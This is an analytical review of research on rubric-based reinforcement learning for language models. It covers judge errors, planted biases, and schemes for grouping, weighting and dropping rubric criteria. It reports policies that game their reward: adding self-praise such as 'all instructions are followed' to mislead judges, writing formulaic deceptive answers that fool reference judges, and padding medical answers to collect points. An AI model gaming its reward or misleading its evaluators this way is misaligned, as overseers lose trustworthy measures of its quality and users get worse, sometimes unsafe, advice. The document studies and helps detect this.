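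Experts don't fully agree with each other either. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, the macro-F1 between two experts' verdicts was 0.813, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each scored about 0.80 against the experts.

The panel might be too strict. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that model judges were systematically stricter than human experts about whether research plans met rubric items, probably because the two groups treated partial fulfilment differently. If the panel is similarly strict, an expert would have granted some of the credits it rejects, particularly those for implied content, and the measured rates might not be lower bounds.

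Deceptive answers can also fool a strong reference judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with judges that reason before giving a score, then evaluated the policies with a larger model. The policies earned high scores from the larger model by writing formulaic, deceptive answers. This also worked on a public benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, where a small Llama model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. A rise in both the training score and the reference score therefore doesn't prove that the answers improved.

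Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance. The same contrast appeared in both fields, so chance is less likely to explain its direction than its exact size.

However, some evidence suggests that a judge's agreement with frontier models is a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on HealthBench and PRBench rubrics with a range of judges and had three frontier models score the results. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the frontier models more than Grok 4.20 did, but its policy scored 0.37 on HealthBench, compared with 0.46 for Grok's. Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, came within about one point of the best judge on average, and its grading cost nearly 99% less than the frontier models'.

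These results are consistent with the others if a cheap judge can still be a capable one. Training with very weak judges still did damage. With one of them, LFM2 24B, the smallest policy finished well below its starting score. However, the runs lasted only about 100 steps, and the researchers ran no dedicated test for reward hacking. A policy's final score can look acceptable even if it earned some of its training reward by gaming the judge.

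### Biases planted on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which mistakes the judge will make. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting one. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to the ordinary rubric score whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature:

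$$r = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary score, and $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a particular format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on both HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, for a total of eight runs. In six of them, the policy learned to produce the rewarded feature, and its total reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell.

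| Dataset | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was among good answers and among the rest before any hacking began. A ratio above 1 means it was more common among the good ones. On both datasets, the lower the ratio, the later the policy found the bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature that often accompanies good answers along with those answers, and that the policy must explore more to find a feature that rarely accompanies them. Six runs are too few to establish this pattern firmly,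 but it suggests that a short training run can miss a weakness that a longer one would expose.

A policy that has found a bonus may still be slow to exploit it fully. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the format 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time. Once the policy had found the format, it also spread more slowly than the other features did, even when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

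Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training. Training raised its score to 47.4 when the reward had no planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1 when the reward included a bonus for self-praise.

CHERRL also lets the researchers test detectors, because they know roughly when the hacking began. They built an agent that reads the training logs without access to the planted bias, compares early answers with late ones, and looks for suspicious changes. Its best version estimated the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average across the six hacked runs. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of those runs.

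### Praise written for the judge

Self-praise arose without being planted in early experiments by He and colleagues at Meta. The policy added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving high rewards. In one published example, a user asks for five number jokes for a kindergarten class, and the policy follows every joke with a note on which requirements it meets. In another, a user asks for a birthday invitation with exactly five exclamation points. The policy writes one, counts the exclamation points, and repeatedly rewrites the invitation within the same answer.

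He and his colleagues responded by adding two criteria to every rubric. One requires the response to be clean, without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the other requires it to be complete, with no cut-off last sentence. Because their reward was all-or-nothing, a response that failed either criterion received no reward.

The researchers say this fully solved the problem in their experiments. They published comparisons of individual answers with and without the new criteria, but no gaming rate. The approach also requires someone to notice a trick and write a criterion against it, and the judge must then recognize the trick. They had trained their judge on experts' verdicts, and they found it harder to fool than the same model without that training.

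### What an expert author can do

An expert can prevent some undeserved credit by making each criterion atomic, or limited to one requirement. If the dose and the repeat blood test are separate criteria, an answer that gives only the dose earns only the points for the dose. An expert can also name the exact claim required. "Recommends 150 mEq over the first four hours" leaves a grader much less room to credit an answer just for being on topic than "discusses bicarbonate dosing" does.

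Under the grading instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues used, an answer need not contain every example listed after "such as", "for example" or "including". A doctor who writes "mentions warning signs, including confusion and muscle cramps" may want both, but an answer that mentions only cramps can earn full credit. Rubric writers therefore need to know how the judge will read their criteria.

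Several studies support careful wording, although they measure judges' agreement with people on existing answers, not gaming during training. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that judges agreed with people about 20 points more when they gave yes/no verdicts than when they could also give partial credit. Some of that gain is expected because yes/no verdicts leave fewer ways to disagree. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) found that representative examples and extra context generally helped, while complex criteria hurt. The same edits did not improve agreement for every judge. On one set of essays, they raised GPT-4o's agreement with people about the quality of the ideas from 0.474 to 0.552, but lowered Llama's agreement about word choice from 0.547 to 0.507.

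Other improvements are up to the developer rather than the rubric's author. *RubricEval* (2026) found that judges were more accurate when they considered one criterion at a time and reasoned explicitly. GPT-4o, a popular judge, scored only 55.97% on the hard part of the RubricEval benchmark.

Clearer wording can also make judges agree with each other more without making them more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the criteria on which five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed with each other more, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement improved. The model didn't see any human verdicts when it rewrote the criteria, so a physician who knew what a criterion was meant to catch might do better.

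Better rubrics do not appear to make up for a weak judge. Liu and colleagues gave rubrics written by the much stronger reference model to judges that don't reason before scoring, and training with those judges still failed to produce good policies. Physicians' rubrics don't seem to solve the problem either, since the 40% over-crediting in *Rubric Dropout* occurred on HealthBench-Hard, where physicians wrote the rubrics. The policy had trained on model-written rubrics, so this result doesn't show what training on the physicians' rubrics would have done, but it does show that GPT-4o-mini often misapplied expert criteria.

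Experts may help more by marking answers for the judge to learn from, as they did at Meta, than by rewording criteria.

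## Answers that satisfy the rubric and are worse

A more accurate judge gives less undeserved credit, but an answer can deserve every point it gets and still be worse for the reader. This happens partly because rubric writers can list what a good answer includes more easily than everything it should avoid. A weighted sum also lets easy points make up for a missed essential, which is how the answer with the overdose scored higher in the bicarbonate example. A policy can exploit both weaknesses even if the judge scores every criterion correctly.

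### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues found many such answers in their medical run with the strong judge. Their panel of three frontier models compared the trained policy's answers to 500 questions with answers from the same model before training (the "untrained model"). The panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it didn't.

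The panel applied the rubric itself, so errors by the training judge can't explain this reversal. Ratings from the judges without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, indicate what went wrong:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
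| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges' instructions probably account for some of the drop. Under them, a response that lists many items but gets several wrong should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. The scale for factual correctness is also based on the number of errors, with one or two minor errors earning a 5 and three or four earning a 3. A longer answer can therefore get a lower rating than a shorter one even if the same share of its claims is false. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but a judge with other instructions might have rated long answers higher.

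Overall quality fell less in training with the strong judge than with the weak one, by 0.95 points rather than 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science. Even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

The reversal was milder on HealthBench questions, where overall quality fell by 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues say this fits with HealthBench's rubrics giving more weight to faults. But the policy had not trained on those rubrics and the judges never saw them, so that weighting can't explain the smaller drop. The questions themselves may have been less prone to the problem.

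### Rubrics that mostly ask for more

The rubrics in this experiment came from RubricHub, the model-written set. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 of its criteria by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. About half of the total weight was for specific statements, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and much of the rest was for lists, disclaimers and style. Criteria that penalize faults, such as medical errors or invented details, carried 8.6%.

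The imbalance is understandable because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer needs, but not every way it could be misleading, bloated or subtly false. During training, the weighted share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for fault criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer.

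Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The researchers followed the same questions through eight checkpoints and found that answers meeting more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). Fault criteria had almost no correlation with length. The proportion of claims that were false didn't change with the number of presence criteria met, so the answers probably contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

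These are only correlations. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a second policy on rubrics with more penalties, so they can't say that the imbalance caused the longer answers or the false claims.

### Easy points for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, attributes the problem to the weighted sum instead. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions, using an ordinary weighted sum of criteria as the reward. They then scored its HealthBench answers in two ways. Rubric coverage, the usual HealthBench score, uses the criteria written for each conversation. The other score uses a smaller set of consensus criteria, which physicians wrote to check whether the response gets the main decision right for the user, such as whether to send someone to the emergency room.

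Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on the consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Physicians wrote both sets of criteria, and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied them to the same answers. Expert authorship therefore did not guarantee that a rubric would detect the problem, because the result depended on what the physicians had asked for.

In one consensus case, a user writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria. One of them requires any emergency referral to be brief and direct enough not to distract the user from seeking care. On average, training made answers about four times as long.

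The researchers measured this incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording how the weighted-sum reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it added 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test changed the reward by 0.3, and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. Since a harmless paraphrase changed the reward by 1.1, the last two changes were no larger than noise. A policy could therefore raise its reward by naming one more relevant item, even if it left out the key recommendation.

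An answer can satisfy more of the rubric and still be worse because each criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward, however hard it is to meet. Deciding correctly whether a patient needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that a small model may lack, while reminding the patient to drink fluids takes almost none. If both criteria carry the same weight, the model will tend to learn the reminder first.

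### Which changes helped

The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time. The scores in this table are averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model's:

| Training reward | Consensus criteria | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, length limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
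| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered only about one point, which suggests that length was not the main problem. The KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from the starting model, helped only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. With the penalty set to 0.04, the policy's answers were nearly as short as before training, and its coverage had barely improved.

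Changing the weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of criteria tagged as critical, gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalized needless tests, but the score on the consensus criteria stayed at about 25. An expert might make roughly the same changes after seeing the answer with the overdose win. Although an expert might have chosen better weights, the result suggests that modest reweighting isn't enough when an answer can earn points on about 30 criteria.

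The judge doesn't seem to be the main cause. With GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from a different model family, scores on the consensus criteria also fell sharply, from 33.7 to 14.4, and the methods ranked in nearly the same order. With a judge related to the one used in training, scores fell less, from 78.0 to 69.8. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians slightly less than physicians agree with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on balanced F1), so the exact scores are less reliable than the comparisons between methods.

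The training questions didn't cause the problem either. Fine-tuning the model on RubricHub's sample answers, without reinforcement learning, raised its consensus score to 66.3. RubricHub had picked each of those answers because it had the highest rubric score of six. The harm therefore came from hundreds of training steps towards a higher rubric score, not from using the rubric to choose the best of a few ordinary answers.

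Changing how the criteria were combined did help. Grouping them without changing their wording recovered almost a third of the lost points, and asking the judge for one overall rating recovered slightly more.

### Criteria that count only together

The study's own method, ProRubric, uses groups of criteria that an answer must meet together. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts each rubric's 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups before training begins. A group earns its full weight if the answer satisfies every criterion in it, and otherwise earns nothing:

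$$V_g = \prod_{j \in g} c_j, \qquad r = \frac{\sum_g W_g V_g}{\sum_g W_g}$$

Here $g$ is a group of criteria, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $j$ and 0 if not. The group's verdict $V_g$ is the product of these values, so it is 1 if the answer complies with every criterion in the group and 0 otherwise. The group's weight $W_g$ is the sum of the absolute values of its criteria's weights.

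Multiplying the scores within a group rewards an improvement on one criterion more when the policy already meets the others often. Suppose a group has five equally weighted criteria, and the policy meets each of the first four half the time, independently. If it goes from never meeting the fifth to always meeting it, the expected reward rises by 6% of the group's weight, compared with 20% under a plain sum. If the policy already meets each of the other four 90% of the time, the gain under the product is 66%. The policy therefore gains little from one easy point in a group it usually fails.

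Grouping criteria doesn't by itself penalize a fault that no criterion mentions, so ProRubric gives each group a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. For example, one training question comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns the 32 criteria in its original rubric into four groups covering emergency care, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. An answer gets no credit for the group on causes if it gives only harmless explanations or states a definite diagnosis.

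In practice, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rewrites each group as a short paragraph that ends with the failure clause. The training judge gives one verdict on the paragraph, so no software multiplies separate verdicts.

Three criteria in the bicarbonate rubric concern safety: the recommended dose, the reason for correcting only part of the deficit, and the warning about overcorrection. Their combined weight is 2.6. The other four criteria concern the calculation and have a combined weight of 2.7. The long answer with the overdose meets only the calculation criteria, so its reward is 2.7/5.3, or 0.51. The short answer with the safe dose meets only the safety criteria and gets 0.49.

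The plain sum gave rewards of 0.68 and 0.49, so grouping removes nearly all of the difference. But the answer with the wrong dose still gets the higher reward, so in an even mix of the two answers GRPO still gives it an advantage of +1 and the other answer −1.

A failure clause can reverse this, but the rubric writer has to attach it to the calculation group, because the long answer has already lost its credit for safety. For example, if that group fails whenever an answer recommends giving the full calculated amount within four hours, the long answer gets 0. To write that clause, the rubric writer has to know, as a physician would, that the correct arithmetic leads to a dangerous dose.

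A strict judge could produce the same result without a clause. The criterion for the worked calculation also requires the answer to mention the reduced dose, and an answer that fails one criterion fails the whole group. Under the plain sum, the same strictness only lowered the long answer's reward to 0.55. Grouping makes each verdict matter more, so a mistaken one does more damage.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) prevents compensation by labelling how criteria depend on each other. Some are foundations, some are bonuses, and some determine whether others apply. For instance, noting that a patient is pregnant activates the criteria about safety in pregnancy. An answer can't receive credit that depends on a requirement it missed. ProRubric doesn't need these labels, but someone or something still has to decide which criteria belong together.

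### How far grouping helped

Training with ProRubric instead of the weighted sum raised the score on the consensus criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1, and raised coverage from 32.1 to 35.0. The ProRubric policy met both physician criteria in its reply about the baby's fever, which was half as long as the other trained policy's, but it still averaged 9,800 characters per answer, compared with 3,000 before training. ProRubric still adds the groups' weights together, so a policy can gain by covering more groups.

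In medicine, simpler methods did about as well as ProRubric. A single overall rating, the implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues had tried earlier, scored 36.7 with the small model and slightly beat ProRubric with Qwen3-8B (47.6 against 45.8). GPT-5.6-luna gave higher scores to plain groups and to the single rating than to ProRubric. Removing most of the failure clauses lowered the consensus score by only 2.3 points. There is therefore good evidence that scoring each criterion separately and adding up the points does harm, but much weaker evidence that ProRubric is the best replacement.

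Putting everything into one group gave a similar consensus score, 36.9, but lower coverage. In about two thirds of the groups of answers, every answer then received the same reward, so those groups gave GRPO no training signal.

Much of the decline under the weighted sum came early. In a second set of runs, the consensus score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and reached 23.8 by step 300. With ProRubric, the score was still 50.3 at step 50 but ended at 35.3. The gap between the methods narrowed after step 50, so grouping seems to slow the decline as well as limit it.

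A model wrote all the groups and failure clauses in this study. Using a different model to write them changed the consensus score by less than two points. Physicians might do better, particularly with failure clauses, but the study didn't test this.

### Subjects where answers did not get worse

The researchers also trained separate policies for science, general dialogue and writing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored answers in all four fields on the same general criteria, such as whether the answer deals with the main request first and avoids needless material. With the weighted sum, the score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

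When judges compared whole answers without a rubric, however, they nearly always preferred the trained policy in writing and usually preferred it in dialogue. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in about 99% of the pairs where it picked a winner, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90%. The trained policy's science answers were more complete but less focused than the untrained model's, and the two judges apparently disagreed about whether the extra content was worth including.

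Part of the difference may come from how easily a policy can earn points by naming an item without analyzing it. In medicine, this earned about a third as much reward as adding real content. In science it earned nothing, because the criteria ask for steps that the policy has to carry out, such as a derivation. Regrouping the science criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the wording mattered in science too.

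This doesn't explain why writing improved, and the researchers leave that question open. The science rubrics also averaged 7.5 criteria per question, compared with about 30 for the others, so four fields are too few to separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's form.

Omitting material can also be a disadvantage. On ResearchQA, a set of questions about the scientific literature, the policy trained with ProRubric scored 61.1 and the one trained with the weighted sum scored 62.9. Some of the questions ask for a thorough survey, and the ProRubric policy sometimes omitted less common methods that the other policy listed.

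### Missing criteria or additive scoring

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to criteria missing from the rubrics, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up the criteria the rubrics include. Putting the same sentences into groups recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, so neither explanation is complete. Grouping should have recovered nearly all of the points if addition were the only cause, and none if missing criteria were.

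The same study also tests the missing-criteria explanation, although its main argument doesn't rely on it. It added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the response to answer what was asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum otherwise unchanged, the consensus score rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it did from regrouping. The added criterion also raised ProRubric's score from 36.8 to 43.1 and the single overall rating's score from 36.7 to 44.1.

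Using both repairs recovers about twice as much of the loss as using either alone, so they work largely independently. Together they still leave more than a third of the loss unexplained. This test also probably overstates how much the added criterion helps, because that criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' consensus criteria, and an ordinary rubric writer wouldn't know in advance exactly which quality the evaluators would check.

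In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found much less benefit from extra criteria. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on RubricHub's medical questions and had GPT-5.4 compare answers without a rubric, using the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues. The policy trained with the ordinary reward beat the untrained model in 3.1% of comparisons. Adding two criteria, one against unnecessary content and one against factual errors, raised this to 4.3%. Giving more weight to criteria that penalize faults raised it to 8.5%.

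The weights may explain why one added criterion helped so much in the first study and two helped so little in the second. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gave its new criterion the average weight of a whole ProRubric group, which is between a fifth and a half of the original rubric's total. In the second study, the two additions were ordinary criteria in a list of about 30, so the others could easily outweigh them. The studies also measured different things, so the contrast is suggestive at most. Still, an expert who adds a missing requirement to a long list may achieve very little unless the scoring rule gives it enough weight.

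### Making every sentence count

The ordinary reward in *Eat Your Precision* produced some strange answers. Asked about allergies and coughing, the policy gave its advice, signed off as "Qwen", and then started again with an "Additional Note" and several more rounds of much the same advice. A reward that only checks whether each point is present doesn't penalize repetition.

Ryu and colleagues therefore added a measure of precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. A judge first identifies which sentences help to meet each criterion. Every criterion has one unit of credit, which its sentences share equally, so three sentences that all make the same point get a third of a unit each. Sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary. The reward, called FORK, combines precision $P$ with the usual weighted share of criteria met, $C$:

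$$r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}$$

When $\beta$ is 1, this is the harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. Values above 1 give more weight to covering the criteria.

With $\beta = 1$, the policy beat the untrained model in 68.0% of comparisons, and its answers were less than half as long as under the ordinary reward. Its coverage was lower (32.5% against 35.7%), but setting $\beta$ to 1.25 removed this difference. GPT-5.4 was instructed to look for much the same qualities that FORK rewards, which could inflate the result. However, when Ryu and colleagues used instructions taken from an earlier study instead, the policy won 84.8% of comparisons.

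A penalty for useless sentences may still only slightly lower the reward of an answer with one dangerous sentence. Suppose the long bicarbonate answer has ten sentences, all necessary and correct except the one recommending the overdose. Its precision is 0.9 and its coverage is 0.68, so with $\beta = 1$ its reward is 0.77. The short answer has perfect precision but coverage of 0.49, so its reward is 0.66. FORK counts the overdose as one bad sentence in ten, just as the weighted sum counts it as one missed criterion in seven.

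### Training on part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout*, from August 2026, keeps the criteria and their weights fixed but varies which criteria count at each step, always using at least three. It scores all the answers to a question on the same criteria, because scores from different rubrics can't be meaningfully compared. The judge still assesses every criterion in a single request, so the method requires no extra judging.

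The method randomly drops rubric criteria at each training step, much as dropout randomly switches off units in a neural network to prevent it from relying too heavily on any one of them. A neat opening list, for example, earns the points for "well organized" only on the steps where that criterion remains. In expectation, the method only rescales the advantages before GRPO standardizes them, but it adds noise, which is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion.

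Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger judge, scored the policies on questions from outside the training set. The table gives the change in its average score late in training, in percentage points, compared with training on the full rubric:

| Policy | Medicine, 30% dropped | Medicine, 50% dropped | Science, 30% dropped | Science, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | +2.0 | +6.4 | +7.0 |
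| Qwen3-4B | +0.7 | +3.0 | +5.3 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +1.7 | 0.0 | +2.4 | +3.4 |

Dropout barely changed the policies' best scores and mainly slowed the decline afterwards. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy lost 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 with half the criteria dropped. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a worse result than dropping none, probably because too few remained to represent a good answer.

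Most of these results come from single runs, and the smaller gains could easily be chance. The researchers repeated one condition, and the largest medical gain in the table disappeared. The 4-billion-parameter medical policy trained with half the criteria dropped scored 26.2 in the first run and 23.1 in the second, compared with 23.2 when trained on the full rubric. The science gains for the largest policy are more convincing because they are bigger and appear at both dropout rates.

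Long rubrics often contain several criteria for the same requirement, which weakens ordinary dropout. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so the requirement disappears half the time. It scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of field and model size, though the 2.8-point gain is measured against the weaker of the two ordinary dropout runs in the repeated medical experiment.

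POW3R takes the opposite approach and gives more weight to criteria on which a group's answers differ, since these are the most informative. Its medical policy scored 27.0, lower than the 28.2 achieved using the full rubric with its original weights. The researchers suggest that the reweighting concentrated training on the criteria that the policy was learning to game.

*Rubric Dropout* measured success with a stronger judge that still used a rubric, so its gains may come partly from fewer judging errors. This measurement also can't show whether readers without the rubric would prefer the answers. The method does little to prevent compensation. If training dropped three of the seven bicarbonate criteria at random, the answer with the overdose would win in 23 of the 35 possible selections, lose in 8 and tie in 4.

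## Rubrics written by experts, by models, and revised during training

Developers can change how they use a rubric by grouping criteria, adding penalties or dropping criteria at random. They can also change who writes it, and several studies have compared rubrics by different authors. Most of these studies measured benchmark scores, which can change for reasons unrelated to whether the model games the rubric.

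### Physicians' rubrics and physicians' answers

The most direct comparison is a small HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues. Physicians' rubrics (34.8%) did about as well as rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers (35.9%) and slightly better than rubrics written without those answers (32.0%). The comparison should have favored the physicians' rubrics, because the test uses rubrics in the same style from the same group of physicians.

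But HealthBench comes with expert-written answers, so the 35.9% probably shows what that model can do when given a physician's answer. If so, the experiment compares two ways of using a physician's time, listing what a good answer needs and writing one, and the two were about equally useful.

The gap between expert help and none is also smaller than it appears from the 32.0% score. Gunjal and colleagues tried six models as rubric writers without reference answers, and the scores ranged from 31.1% to 34.2%. GPT-4o's rubrics led to the highest score, within a point of the score from the physicians' rubrics. Even rubrics from Qwen-7B, a model no bigger than the policy, led to a score of 31.9%. All six scores were at least seven points above the 23.9% from plain scoring with no rubric, so having a rubric for each question mattered more than who wrote it. The scores have no error bars, and a difference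 of a point or two could be chance.

These results don't measure gaming. The judge gave only overall ratings, so there were no scores for individual criteria to check, and nobody compared the answers without a rubric. One policy can reach 35% on HealthBench with short, accurate answers and another by mentioning everything.

### Physicians correcting a model's draft

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, tested expert editing on a larger scale. They collected 7,034 medical questions that people had asked chatbots, each with two competing answers, and three physicians independently chose the better answer to each question. GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria from the question, both answers and the majority's choice. A physician then flagged wrong, ambiguous or missing criteria, and a second physician checked the changes. If they disagreed, the rubric went through another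 round. About three quarters of the rubrics needed only one round.

The project paid 111 physicians $24 an hour for a total of 632 hours, or about $15,000. That is 5.4 minutes and just over $2 per question, which seems to include choosing between the answers as well as editing the rubric. A physician can correct a wrong dose in that time, but can hardly think through how a policy might game each criterion.

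The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the drafts and on the edited versions. They also tried a third kind of rubric, based on shared principles:

| Benchmark | Before training | Unedited drafts | Edited by physicians | From shared principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 40.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 | 51.1 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 5.2 | 21.2 | 22.9 | 24.4 |
| LLMEval-Med, reasoning | 39.2 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 42.2 |
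| LLMEval-Med, understanding | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics | 66.1 | 85.3 | 81.7 | 80.7 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 15.0 | 34.9 | 39.7 | 37.0 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.2 | 50.5 | 55.3 | 51.0 |

Editing improved six of the seven scores, including both scores on Arena-Hard, a test of general ability. But on HealthBench-Hard, the drafts alone account for 16.0 of the 17.7 points gained. The drafts already reflected the physicians' choices between answers, so the comparison shows only the value of editing, not of expert input as a whole.

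Lyu and colleagues write that the physicians' work made safety-critical behaviour more consistent. The only safety score in the table fell by 3.6 points.

The paper also credits the edits with reducing reward hacking caused by vague criteria. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it in the main text or the appendices. It does not count undeserved credits or compare answers without a rubric.

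The training runs were probably too short to settle the matter anyway. They typically stopped within 20 steps, when performance levelled off, whereas hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in the experiments with planted biases described earlier. Steps aren't equivalent across studies, but 20 steps give a policy little opportunity to find the weak points in any rubric.

### How much physicians agree

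The physicians in ClinAlign often disagreed about which answer was better. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the questions and split two to one on the rest. Their overall kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.47, which is usually considered moderate. They agreed with each other more than with the ordinary users who had originally rated the answers, so they shared some professional standard.

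Physicians may disagree less about single criteria than about whole answers, where kappa was 0.47. Two doctors can agree that an answer omits the dose and still disagree about whether it is worse than a rambling answer that gives the correct dose. The disagreement over whole answers still matters to anyone who wants experts to settle whether a policy has been gaming its rubric, because the experts' preferences will be split on many questions.

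The result for shared principles gives another reason to doubt the value of editing each rubric. Lyu and colleagues grouped similar criteria from the physicians' rubrics, had GPT-5.1 summarize each group, and asked physicians to refine the summaries into 119 principles for different situations. For example, when a case might be urgent, an answer should have a calm tone, list the next steps in order, and specify when and where to seek emergency care. For each question, GPT-5.1 selected the relevant principles (about 23 on average) and turned them into a rubric, which no physician had to check.

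These rubrics matched the edited ones on HealthBench and did slightly better on HealthBench-Hard, but worse on the other five scores. Using the principles to write rubrics for another 16,872 questions raised the scores to 52.9 on HealthBench and 27.2 on HealthBench-Hard. For a developer who wants higher benchmark scores, reusing what physicians have already said looks like better value than paying them to edit every rubric.

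Gaming could change that calculation. A principle that applies to thousands of questions produces thousands of similar criteria, so a trick that wrongly earns credit on one may work on all the others. A loophole in a rubric for a single question would add much less to the policy's total reward. ClinAlign's training runs were too short to show whether this happens.

### What physicians put in a rubric

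The strongest hint that physicians' rubrics might be harder to game comes from their content. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted HealthBench's criteria in the same way as those of RubricHub, the model-written set on which they had trained their policies. The table shows how each set divides its weight:

| What the criterion checks | HealthBench (physicians) | RubricHub (models) |
|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 31.6% | 49.4% |
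| A safety disclaimer | 18.6% | 8.4% |
| A list of items | 12.6% | 17.9% |
| Style and communication | 8.6% | 11.3% |
| Mention of a topic | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Absence of factual errors | 7.8% | 3.6% |
| Absence of other unwanted content | 14.7% | 5.0% |

The last two rows, which cover faults, together make up 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench but only 8.6% in RubricHub. A policy that pads its answers with unchecked claims therefore risks a larger penalty under the physicians' criteria. But the physicians also gave safety disclaimers more than twice the weight that RubricHub did, and disclaimers were what the policy trained on RubricHub learned to add most. The physicians' rubrics could be harder to game with unchecked claims but easier to game with disclaimers.

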